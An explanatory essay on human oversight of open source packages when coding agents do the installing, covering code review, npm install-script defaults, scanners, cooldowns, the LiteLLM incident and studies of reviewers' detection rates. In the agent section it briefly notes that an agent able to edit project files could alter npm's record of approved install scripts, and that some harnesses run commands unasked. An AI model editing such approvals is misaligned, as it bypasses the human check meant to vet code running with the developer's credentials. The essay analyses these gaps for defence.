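# Human oversight of open source software when automated agents do the installing

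## How open source code reaches its users and who was expected to check it

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They build on packages, which are published bundles of code that other software can install and use, and they download them from a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package that a piece of software needs is one of its dependencies. Dependencies usually have their own dependencies, which are transitive dependencies of the original software, so one install can bring in code written by a great many strangers.

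Open source security has long rested on the assumption that someone other than the author reads a change before release, and that whoever installs a package takes some care to check what it is. Coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, now do much of the installing. How much this matters depends on what people could see and were relied on to do at each step before agents arrived.

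### From a proposed change to a published package

A contributor who finds a bug in a small date-parsing library, for example, can write a fix and send the project a pull request, a proposal showing the lines to remove and add. Anyone can read the proposal on a public project, but in practice the project relies on a maintainer to check it. A maintainer is a person with the right to change the project's code or publish its releases.

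In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the project accepts it. The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, usually with the contributor's explanation and some test results, and has to judge whether the change works and whether it does anything else. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft from an industry framework for protecting software on its way to users, recommends that two people review every change, including those written by a robot. A second reader could have caught the change in the SushiSwap case, described in SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, where a contractor with access to the cryptocurrency platform's code altered it to redirect funds to the contractor.

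A two-person rule guarantees that someone approves a change, but not that they read it. SLSA lists several threats that its framework does not address, including two trusted people working together, a harmful change that looks harmless, and a reviewer who approves without reading. Some changes are also nearly unreadable, such as an edit to an image file, which the review page may show only as a comparison of raw data.

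Once the maintainer accepts the fix, the project builds the package, turning source code into the files that users will download. The maintainer and the operator of the build service can watch this step, but outsiders generally see only the finished package. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruder compromised the build platform and inserted harmful behaviour during each build, so reading the source would not have revealed it. One answer to this problem is a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced a package. An installer can compare it with what the project normally uses, but it does not show that the source is harmless or that anyone reviewed it.

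Next, the maintainer, or an automated job holding the maintainer's credentials, uploads the new version to the registry. SLSA describes the upload of a package that does not match its official source as "the most direct threat because it is the easiest to pull off". In the event-stream incident, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version without making any matching change to the public source, so someone could have read the project's entire repository without finding anything wrong.

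npm now has a staged form of publishing, in which a package goes public only after a person approves it with a second login factor. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, an article for the security company Socket, describes this as part of npm's move away from long-lived publishing credentials. The approval confirms that someone with the right login meant to publish. That person may or may not have looked inside the package.

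### From the registry to a running program

The installer, the person or agent that runs the install, first has to choose a package from the registry. The registry page gives a name, a description, a release history and often a link to the source, and the installer is responsible for picking the intended package rather than a lookalike. An attacker exploited this step by uploading a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool.

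Software makes most of the choices after that. SurviveJS's *Managing dependencies*, a guide for JavaScript developers, explains that npm by default records a range of acceptable versions instead of one exact version. npm can then install a later release of the date library within that range without anyone asking for it. Recording an exact version fixes only the direct dependency, because the packages underneath it still have ranges of their own. npm therefore writes a lockfile, which records every version an install selected so that the next install can use the same ones. Without a lockfile, a project may get different code from one install to the next without any person having decided on the change.

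The package manager, the program that carries out the install, then downloads the files. Whoever is installing the package could now read the published code itself, not just the source it supposedly came from. Reading the published code is more useful against attacks like the one on event-stream. It is also harder work, because projects often compress published JavaScript into a form that people struggle to follow, and the transitive dependencies arrive at the same time.

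Until recently, reading a package's code after downloading it could already be too late, because npm ran install scripts by default, including those in transitive dependencies. These scripts are code in a package that runs automatically during installation, and many have honest purposes, such as compiling a component for the user's machine. GitHub, which runs npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). Attackers favour them because, as GitHub explains, a script can steal credentials during the install instead of waiting for somebody to run the package's ordinary code.

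That default changed in July 2026. Version 12 of npm does not run dependencies' install scripts unless whoever runs the install allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The rival package manager pnpm had made the same change earlier. Gooding notes that npm skips the script, prints a warning and lets the install succeed. Somebody then has to decide whether to approve the script. npm's list of pending approvals shows the command each script would run, but not what that command goes on to do, such as which files it reads or whether it contacts the network. In November 2026, pnpm added a summary at the end of each install that names the scripts that ran, lists any packages marked as deprecated and gives a security verdict on the lockfile.

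Blocking install scripts prevents them from running harmful code during installation, but harmful code elsewhere in the package can still run when the program loads it. By then it is up to the program's users to notice, and they mostly see what the program does rather than its code. They can tell when a date library returns the wrong month, and the project relies on them to report it.

### Linus's law and Glass's objection

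The best-known argument for trusting this arrangement relies on those users. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, the programmer Eric Raymond (1997) argued that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that every bug will be easy for someone to fix. He named this Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

The slogan is a shorter, looser version of a claim Raymond makes in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. He writes that with a large enough base of beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Beta-testers try software before it is finished, so much of the looking that the slogan describes consists of running the program and seeing it fail. Raymond explains that more users stress a program in more ways, bring different tools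 and habits to the problem, and can hunt for bugs in parallel without much coordination. Torvalds added the correction that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder.

Raymond's main evidence for Linus's Law was Linux itself. He argued that if the law were false, a system that large, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. This inference is reasonable for Linux in the 1990s, which had an unusually large and keen following. It is much weaker for a date library with one maintainer, even if many programs depend on it.

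Robert Glass, in *Standing in Front of the Open Source Steamroller*, a chapter in a 2005 collection on open source, objected that Linus's law assumes thorough reading that nobody has shown to happen. Glass argued that volunteers read the code that interests them and spend little or no time on the rest. He wrote that there was no data on how much of any open source code people review, which made the belief in many eyeballs "naive and, in the end, unprovable". He also pointed out that only programmers can usefully read code, while most users of business and scientific software, the largest categories, are not programmers.

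Glass's point about missing evidence was fair, but "unprovable" goes too far, because researchers can count reviews, plant flaws to see who spots them and ask installers what they checked. The argument about non-programmers is also weaker for packages, since the people who install a date library are nearly all programmers who can read the code, though they may not do so. Glass found too little evidence to say whether open source or commercial software was more secure.

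People have since applied the law to security as well as debugging, but its original mechanism works less well there. Users notice a bug such as a wrong date, but a security flaw may cause no trouble in ordinary use, and an attacker who plants code has every reason to hide it, so having many satisfied users may do little to expose either. The argument intensified in the spring of 2014, when every security writer was discussing it, according to Geer and Corman's *Almost Too Big to Fail*. SLSA now gives a more cautious version, in which a large, engaged user base "may increase the likelihood" that reviewers detect bad code and may shorten the time before someone notices code the reviewers missed.

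### Accidents, attacks and two kinds of reader

Evidence about whether having more reviewers helps find bugs is easy to misapply, because the word "bug" covers different problems. A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an attacker can use. A malicious release is a published package version that contains deliberately harmful code. Someone who plants harmful code is trying to fool reviewers, unlike a contributor who makes a mistake, so a project that catches most honest mistakes may still be poor at catching attacks.

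Vulnerabilities and malicious releases also call for opposite responses from the installer. Once a vulnerability is public, the safe course is to move to the corrected version promptly. With a malicious release, the newest version does the damage, which is the reason for a cooldown, a rule that refuses package versions published less than a set time ago. A planted change that looks benign, which SLSA calls a "bugdoor", falls in between. It is an attack by intent, but a reviewer can see only the code, not the intent.

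Review by a project is also separate from inspection by an installer. A reviewer reads a few changed lines before release and can consult the surrounding code, while an installer gets a finished package after release, usually along with several others. In the SushiSwap case, a reviewer was in the position to stop the harm. In the event-stream case, reviewing the public source could not have helped, because only someone examining the published package could have seen the malicious code.

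An agent that runs an install replaces the person who would have done it, but does not change the role of the project's reviewers. A study showing that reviewers catch many flaws therefore does not show what is lost when a person stops doing the install. Similarly, evidence that installers never open a package would not be an argument against code review.

### How a coding agent installs a package

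A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that passes it tasks, runs its commands and sets its permissions. *Update from Hell* (2026), a test of agents on dependency upgrades, similarly defines the harness as the agent runner or interface without the model. OpenAI explains that a model on its own can only propose a command, so something else has to run it.

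*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt with a list of available tools, one of which runs commands on the computer. The prompt also describes the sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, and includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The model replies with either a final message or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model replies with a final message, and a single turn can involve hundreds of tool requests.

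An install is one pass through this loop, and it can happen even if the user never mentioned a package. *YUL* (2026), a study of outdated dependencies, gives agents 60 tasks worded to avoid mentioning any package. One task asks for a Python project to do heavy numerical work. The agent may decide to install NumPy, a standard package for such work, or it may write the calculations itself. If it chooses NumPy, the model proposes an install command and the harness runs it, with or without asking the user, depending on the permissions. Any warning about a skipped install script then goes back into the model's prompt, and a person sees it only by reading the session log.

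Agents also install packages when they change or test existing software. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people, and describe agents adding, removing and updating packages. Entirely new dependencies seem uncommon. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found them in 1.3% of agents' pull requests overall and 6.1% of those for C#. These figures probably understate how often agents install packages, since an agent may install a project's existing dependencies to run its tests without adding a new one to the pull request.

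Permissions determine how much harm a bad package can do. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that an agent may run dozens of commands for one task without anyone reviewing each of them, and that it uses the developer's own credentials and file access. An install script started by the agent has the same access as one started by the developer, unless a sandbox limits it. The approval step in npm 12 does not guarantee human review either. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) reports that npm records approvals in a project file. An agent that can edit the project's files can edit that one too, unless the harness forbids it.

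People can still check an install at several points. The harness can ask the user to approve the install command, but the command typically names only the requested package, not its transitive dependencies. A colleague can review the resulting pull request, but by then the package's code may already have run on the developer's machine. The harness can also leave the decision to a pre-install check, a fixed program that tests a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. Monperrus demonstrates a related control in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a small program examines each proposed command and can block it before the harness runs it.

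## Three views of what is lost when an agent installs the software

When a coding agent installs software, nobody has to type the command, and often nobody reads it. People disagree about how much protection is lost with that step. On the pause view, a person's brief look before installing was a real safeguard. On the scanner view, people hardly ever checked anything, and the protection comes from registries and from companies that scan packages for malicious code. On the crowd view, each person's check was weak, but many different users collectively noticed bad releases, delayed installing them and reported them.

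Only the pause view has authors who argue for it directly as a point about agents. The other two views have to be assembled from several writers, most of whom were discussing other questions, such as whether to wait before installing new releases.

### The pause before installing

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, make the clearest case for the developer's pause before installing a package. They write that millions of developers install Python packages every day without verifying the name, source or contents, and that no mainstream package manager treats installation as a security matter. In their account, "the brief manual review before a developer hits enter" has kept the risk tolerable, because the developer may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar registry address.

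A project's setup instructions may tell the reader to fetch a package from an address unrelated to PyPI. A developer who copies the command sees the address briefly and may wonder about it. When an agent reads the same instructions, the harness may run the command immediately. Three of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested ran commands without asking, in the settings they used, and none of the four automatically verified a package's name, source or version. A developer may also notice an unexpected script running during the install and cut the connection, while an agent working through a long task may dismiss the same output as irrelevant.

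Two other practitioners, Gumbley and Ryan, share the worry. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, they write that the scope for malicious action "increases dramatically when you auto accept changes". They want a person to stay involved, but they also warn of approval fatigue, in which developers come to trust an AI system's output without understanding it. If a harness asks permission fifty times an hour, developers may therefore approve its requests without stopping to consider them.

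*The End of Open Source* (Ratner, 2026) recounts that when Ratner began shipping software about thirty years ago, using someone else's component meant a purchase order, a vendor evaluation and a legal review. Package managers replaced all that with one line in a project file. Ratner calls most of the old process theatre, but a similar exercise in the payments industry, listing every component for an assessment, occasionally turned up something nobody knew was there. Ratner now builds agents that install packages as part of their work, and writes that "the last human checkpoint is disappearing". Yet the essay ends by saying of open source in general that "There was never anybody standing at that door." Both statements can be true if people were present but seldom looked, and that possibility is the main difficulty for the pause view.

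Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group, so they do not establish how often people looked at a package before installing it. Their claim, which they call "mechanistic rather than comparative", is that agents remove a safeguard that developers apply with some probability above zero. They also cite research showing that developers judge packages by reputation instead of reading the code, and a measurement by Tschacher of 45,334 installs of lookalike packages in two weeks. Tschacher's count shows that the pause before installing failed many times, but it leaves out people who noticed the wrong name and stopped, so it cannot give the share of these mistakes that a pause catches.

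### Scanners and registries

*More, and More Extensive, Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) states the premise of the scanner view, that checking package updates "was never something most people did" and that automated systems could plausibly do it well. The essay adds that most programmers are bad at reading code closely enough to spot something underhanded, and that language models are good at it. If so, an agent that runs an install mostly replaces someone who was not checking the code.

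Many installs had no person for a coding agent to replace. Update bots, which upgrade a project's dependencies or propose the upgrade, were in wide use before coding agents. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that if a bot runs soon after an attacker publishes a malicious release, the code can enter a project "without a human ever seeing it". Even a person who types the install command may not know what will arrive. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated that 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a package for using AI models from many providers, fetched whatever version was newest. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) says the developers who would benefit most from a cooldown are those who install "without thinking about supply chain security".

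William Woodruff has given the fullest account of who protects users instead. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), he argued that projects should wait before adopting new releases so that security companies have time to find malicious code. These companies have a financial reason to find it quickly, since a discovery brings them publicity and customers. Critics objected that waiting depends on other people getting hacked first. Woodruff replied in carlana's thread on *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that recent attacks, including the one on LiteLLM, "were detected by scanning parties, not by users being victimized". He wrote that users did get hurt, but that timely discovery did not require it.

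Woodruff was defending cooldowns, and he does not claim that agents make safe installers. His argument still matters for agents because, if scanners find malicious releases whether or not anyone installs them, discovery depends little on whether a person or an agent runs the install.

PyPI's practice gives this some support. About 700 to 800 new projects appear on the registry each day, far too many for its staff to read, so PyPI works with security researchers who scan packages and report malware through a priority channel. When attackers published malicious releases of telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service, reports from a pool of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload. The scanners therefore didn't help any agent or person who installed the release in the first hour.

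The scanner view therefore depends on a delay as well as a scanner. According to *Package managers need to cool down*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation wanted every package manager to support a cooldown, to bring response times "back into the realm of human intervention". That would restore a pause, but for researchers and registry staff to use rather than the developer. In yossarian's thread on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, Woodruff granted that much current malware is crude and that scanners may become less accurate as attackers improve.

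### Many different users

The crowd view starts from the idea that weak checks can add up. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, states the general principle that protection comes from stages that are "unlikely to fail in the same place at the same time". The paper does not discuss people installing packages, but the principle applies to them too. Like Raymond's argument about bugs, the crowd view relies on users differing from one another. For example, one developer misses a strange file, another installs the release a week late, and a third wonders why their computer has become slow.

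This differs from the pause view because the useful observation can come after the install, as it did in the LiteLLM attack. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that an attacker published the malicious version at 10:52 on 24 March 2026. According to the timeline in FutureSearch's follow-up, it reached an engineer's computer six minutes later. Nobody had chosen the package; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had started a plugin that needed LiteLLM. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. The engineer rebooted and began investigating with Claude Code, suspecting at first that Claude Code had run out of control. They found the malware by 11:40 and wrote to PyPI at noon.

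PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, by which time they had more than 119,000 downloads. The security advisory published by Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch as the reporter. These reports are hard to reconcile with Woodruff's statement that scanning parties detected the LiteLLM attack. They do not refute his wider argument, because a scanner might have detected the malware soon afterwards if no user had, and the attackers' bug made this malware unusually easy to notice.

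An AI tool brought the package in, a person noticed the trouble, and an agent helped explain it, so the case doesn't show that agents stop users from noticing and reporting problems either. It mattered that the crash happened on a machine somebody was using. In a temporary sandbox on a remote server, it might have looked like one more failed task.

The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, was discovered in a similar way. A participant in yossarian's thread recalls that an unaffiliated user of a test version of Debian noticed that remote logins had slowed down. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) asks whether fewer people would have suffered, or discovery would have taken longer, if fewer had adopted that version early. Critics of cooldowns have since argued about whether it is fair to rely on early users in this way, but the crowd view depends only on the factual claim that early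 users sometimes notice the problem first.

Agents could weaken this process by separating users from the software they depend on. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) contrasts a developer who picks packages, reads their documentation and talks to maintainers with one whose agent chooses the packages and who "may not know which upstream components were used". The paper analyses the economic effect, which is that maintainers lose the attention that rewards their work. Security could suffer too, because people are unlikely to report a fault in a package they do not know they have.

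There are two good replies to the crowd view. The first is that people are less varied than it suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. The second is that agents could do some of the reporting. A harness could be designed to record every package it installs, flag unusual behaviour and notify the registry, and it would then report more reliably than most developers.

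### Counting the stops lost

A simple formula helps to show where the views part. Call it a stop when an installer abandons a malicious release before any of its code runs. Then:

**stops lost = installs × chance of meeting a malicious release × (share a person would stop − share an agent would stop)**

In a hypothetical case, agents take over one million installs from people, and 100 of those installs (1 in 10,000) involve a malicious release. If people would have stopped 5% of the 100 and agents stop none, 5 more malicious installs go through after the switch. The other 95 would have gone through either way.

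The pause view and the scanner view disagree most about the term in brackets. With the same 100 encounters, the result changes as follows.

| Illustrative assumption | Share a person stops | Share an agent stops | Stops lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The pause often works | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| The pause works now and then | 5% | 0% | 5 |
| People almost never check | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Agents check better than people | 5% | 50% | −45 |

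A negative result means that agents stop more attacks than people do. This is a real possibility for some attacks, since Bagmar and Saraf found agents good at catching obvious misspellings and mostly poor at catching untrusted sources. Averaging the two could mislead, because attackers choose their methods. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60 of the 100 encounters involve misspelled names and 40 involve untrusted sources. If people stop 5% of each kind, they stop 5 in all. If agents stop 90% of the misspelled names and none of the untrusted sources, they stop 54, which is 49 more than people. But if attackers moved entirely to untrusted sources, the same agents would stop none of the 100, while people would still stop 5.

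The scanner view also disputes the middle term, the chance that an installer meets a malicious release. Faster scanning and a cooldown lower that chance, so a weak check at installation matters less. If they cut the chance to 1 in 100,000, there would be 10 encounters instead of 100, and the number of lost stops would fall from 5 to 0.5.

The number of installs should also include only those that an agent took over from a person, because installs by an update bot never involved a human pause. Agents may also install more than people did. *More, and More Extensive, Supply Chain Attacks*, although hopeful about automated checking, says that agents "massively speed up" the use of unvetted dependencies. If agents ran three million installs where people would have run one million, the original odds would produce 300 encounters with malicious releases. If none were stopped, all 300 would get through,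 compared with 95 before. By the formula, only 5 of the extra 205 are due to lost stops, because it applies only to the one million installs that agents took over. The other 200 come from the two million additional installs, and 190 of those would have got through even if agents had been as careful as people.

### What the formula leaves out

Holders of the crowd view could accept all the numbers above and still object that the formula treats each install as if it affected only the installer. A stop protects one installer, but a report can protect everyone who would have come later. Suppose all 100 encounters involve a single release, and a report after the fortieth leads the registry to remove it. The report prevents 60 encounters, twelve times the 5 stops in the first example. The person who sends the report need not have stopped anything, as at FutureSearch, where the malware had already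 run.

The formula also uses an average, which doesn't show whether people notice the same malicious releases or different ones. A 5% share could mean that a different 5% of people notice each malicious release, so someone notices every widely installed one. Or it could mean that everyone notices the same 5% of releases and misses the other 95%. The number of stops is the same in both cases, but people report far more releases in the first. This matters for agents because many of them run on the same few models and may miss the same releases.

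### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- How often does a person who is about to install a malicious release stop? If the answer is almost never, little remains of the pause view, however badly agents perform.
- Which attacks do agents stop that people miss, and which do they miss that people would have stopped?
- How many of the installs that agents now run had a person paying attention before, and how many extra installs do agents add?
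- Who usually finds a malicious release first, and would scanners have found it in time without any users to report it? The accounts of the LiteLLM attack already conflict on this.
- Do people still notice and report trouble when an agent chose the package, and do different agents overlook the same releases?

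## How often code review catches accidental vulnerabilities

The most reliable way to measure how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities is to put known flaws into a change, ask programmers to review it and count how many report them. In these experiments, reviewers missed more vulnerabilities than they found when nobody mentioned security, and did much better when asked to look for them. Studies of real projects cannot give an overall rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there were to catch, but they show which types of flaw experienced teams let through.

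### Experiments with known flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 participants, most of them working programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines to Java code that managed employees' vacation days. The researchers did not mention their interest in security. They wrote two versions of the change, each with one vulnerability caused by failing to check user input. One version was open to SQL injection, a standard textbook example in which an attacker's input changes a database query. The other accepted a negative number of vacation days, so the company would pay employees for days they were supposed to buy.

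Of the 80 participants who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection flaw. Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the missing check on the number. Both flaws are easy to fix, and the participants could see all the code they needed. Those who caught the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. Many reviewers seem to recognise familiar patterns rather than work out what a bad input could do.

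The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check. Sixty of the 146 participants (41%) never found the flaw in the code they reviewed. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary bug elsewhere in the code for the vulnerability.

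The researchers included that bug to test whether participants were making an effort. About half found it, and those who did were not detectably more likely to find the vulnerability, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the misses. One participant who succeeded on the second attempt said they had spent the first looking for good programming practices.

Reviewers also miss flaws when security is their only task. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, so their apparent skill may partly have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

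### What happens when someone asks for a security review

Reviewers normally get no warning that a flaw exists. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of asking reviewers to look for security problems, which a project could do every day. Their 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that registered users for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. The program wrote the user's password and email address to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

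The researchers divided participants at random into four groups, with these results:

| What the reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| A request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
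| The request and a 7-item checklist made for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the effect of the request as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio. Across the two flaws, reviewers who were told nothing about security made 8 of 66 possible finds (12%), while those who received only the request made 44 of 82 (54%). The probability of detection was therefore about four and a half times as high with the request, which is still a large effect for a short instruction. The odds, which compare finds with misses, rose from 8 against 58 to 44 against 38, a little over eight times as high.

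Participants' explanations help show why it worked. Reviewers in the first group often said they had been focusing on something else, such as the code's structure. One had expected "some separate security assessment" to deal with the password protection. The only person in that group who noticed the password in the log worked for a bank that warns its staff about exactly this mistake.

The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one, which contained only items relevant to the change. A likely reason is that a checklist can remind reviewers to examine the password protection, but reviewers still have to know that MD5 is weak. One participant had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

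The table also allows a rough comparison between asking reviewers to look for security problems and simply adding reviewers. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a flaw, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds it is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For the password in the log, *p* was about 3% without the request and 46% with it. By this formula, a project would need about 20 uninstructed reviewers to match one who had received the request. For the weak password protection, it would need four. The figure of 20 is uncertain because only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found the logged password. The formula also overstates how much large groups catch, because real reviewers do not fail independently. For example, reviewers who have never learned that MD5 is weak will all miss that flaw.

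These rates may overstate or understate how often everyday review catches vulnerabilities. Of the 522 people who opened the link to the 2022 experiment, 357 dropped out, and those who stayed were probably more interested in reviewing than most. But participants had never seen the code and had nothing at stake, while a maintainer knows the project and may read more carefully when real users depend on the result.

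### Why review comments cannot give a detection rate

Real projects keep public records of what their reviewers wrote, so it is tempting to count the comments about security and treat the count as a measure of how well review works. The quantity of interest is:

**detection rate = flaws caught ÷ (flaws caught + flaws missed)**

Review comments record only the flaws that reviewers caught, not the share they caught. Suppose reviewers on a project comment on 60 vulnerabilities in a year. The comments would be the same whether they missed 40 others and caught 60%, or missed 540 and caught 10%. A low number of comments also does not mean that reviewers are inattentive, because the programmers may be writing code with few flaws.

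*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined 432,585 review comments from four projects belonging to OpenStack, which makes cloud computing software, and Qt, which makes tools for building graphical programs. A keyword search and a manual check found 614 comments that identified a security defect, or about one in 700. Reviewers in these projects seldom discussed security, but the count doesn't measure how often they overlooked security defects.

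The share also depends heavily on what researchers count. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, and PHP, a programming language for websites. In a preliminary sample of 800 comments, only 6 (under 1%) explicitly mentioned a vulnerability, but 151 (19%) raised what the researchers call a coding weakness, meaning a fault that could lead to a security problem, such as a miscalculated size.

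Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied security defects that reviewers missed as well as ones they caught. They searched 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, an open source operating system, and identified 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. Separately, they traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

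The 58% obtained by dividing 516 by the total of 890 is not a detection rate, because the researchers found the two groups by different methods and neither group is complete. Their keyword search would have missed flaws that reviewers described in unusual words, and the bug tracker contains only flaws that somebody later discovered. The true rate could be higher or lower than 58%.

The Chromium OS data from Paul and colleagues can show which flaws reviewers tend to miss and under what conditions, but the researchers did not intend the data to measure how often code review catches vulnerabilities. They borrowed the design from medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with people who do not to find out what distinguishes them. Such a study can suggest that smoking contributes to a disease without revealing how common the disease is.

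### The flaws that get through

The differences between types of flaw in Chromium OS were very large:

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Using a potentially dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
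| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a reviewer has to understand to find each kind of flaw. Someone who knows which functions are dangerous can spot one in a single line. A reviewer may have to follow a piece of memory through several files to see that the program uses it after releasing it. A flaw that depends on code outside the changed lines is therefore easy to overlook.

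The table may somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Reviewers can object to a dangerous function that no attacker could have exploited, and the study would count that as a catch. If they let the same function through and it never caused trouble, it would probably not appear in the bug tracker as a miss. Still, the result for input checks is consistent with the 2021 experiment, in which four out of five reviewers initially overlooked the missing check on a number.

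Charoenwet and colleagues found another mismatch between the security concerns that reviewers raised and the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL and PHP publicly reported over roughly the same years. Errors in handling memory buffers, where programs hold data temporarily, accounted for 21% of the known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL but only 4% of reviewers' security concerns. In PHP, the shares were 29% and 3%. Six other categories, including authentication and mismatched data types, accounted for more than a fifth of the concerns but only about 4% of the known vulnerabilities.

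The second result may mean that reviewers focus on problems that seldom matter, or that these problems seldom become vulnerabilities because reviewers catch them. The comments alone do not show which. The shortage of comments about memory is harder to dismiss, because memory flaws are known to have reached users.

Heartbleed is the best-known accidental vulnerability in OpenSSL. The program did not check a length supplied by the other computer, so it could send back private data from the server's memory. The flaw affected many servers between 2012 and 2014. Charoenwet and colleagues cite Durumeric and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers could have prevented it by noticing the missing check. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users at the time, but their servers kept working normally despite the flaw.

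### Whether more reviewers or more experience helps

Paul and colleagues included the number of reviewers in their analysis because, under Linus's law, more readers should miss fewer defects. They found no significant effect. This is one of the few direct tests of the law on security flaws, but it is not decisive. A team may assign extra reviewers to the changes it considers hardest, which would hide any benefit they bring. The analysis also covers only reviewers, not the much larger group of users on whom Raymond's original argument relied.

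Other studies of whole projects disagree with one another. Braz and colleagues cite work by Thompson and Wagner on more than three thousand open source projects, which concluded that code review reduces security bugs. They also cite studies that found more reviewers improved security, and a study of Chromium by Meneely and colleagues that contradicted this finding. A project that reviews more of its code may well be better run in other respects, so even the favourable results do not isolate the effect of review.

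The evidence on reviewers' experience is also mixed. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw if they had often reviewed the same file before, but less likely the more reviews they had done overall. Paul and colleagues suggest that prolific reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviewing does not teach people to spot security flaws. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better. Both findings could hold if regular practice helps but a heavy workload cancels the benefit, though neither study tested this.

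The scope and purpose of the change made a clearer difference. The number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor in the analysis, and reviewers caught fewer flaws when it touched many. The odds of catching a flaw were about four and a half times as high when the change was meant to fix a bug. Paul and colleagues think reviewers may be more cautious with bug fixes. If so, the label "bug fix" gives reviewers a reason to expect trouble, a little like the request in the 2022 experiment.

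### Flaws that reviewers notice but projects do not fix

A reviewer who spots a vulnerability still has to persuade someone to deal with it. Yu and colleagues identified 614 security defects in OpenStack and Qt. Reviewers raised 539 of them, and developers resolved 355 of those 539 (66%). The 355 include defects in changes that the author abandoned, because the flawed code never entered the project.

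Proposing a specific solution seems to have helped. Developers resolved 81% of defects when the reviewer proposed one, compared with 60% when the reviewer only pointed out the problem. However, reviewers may find it easier to propose solutions for simple defects, which developers would have fixed anyway. The most common reason given in the discussions for leaving a defect unresolved was that it was not worth fixing at the time, followed by disagreement between the developer and the reviewer.

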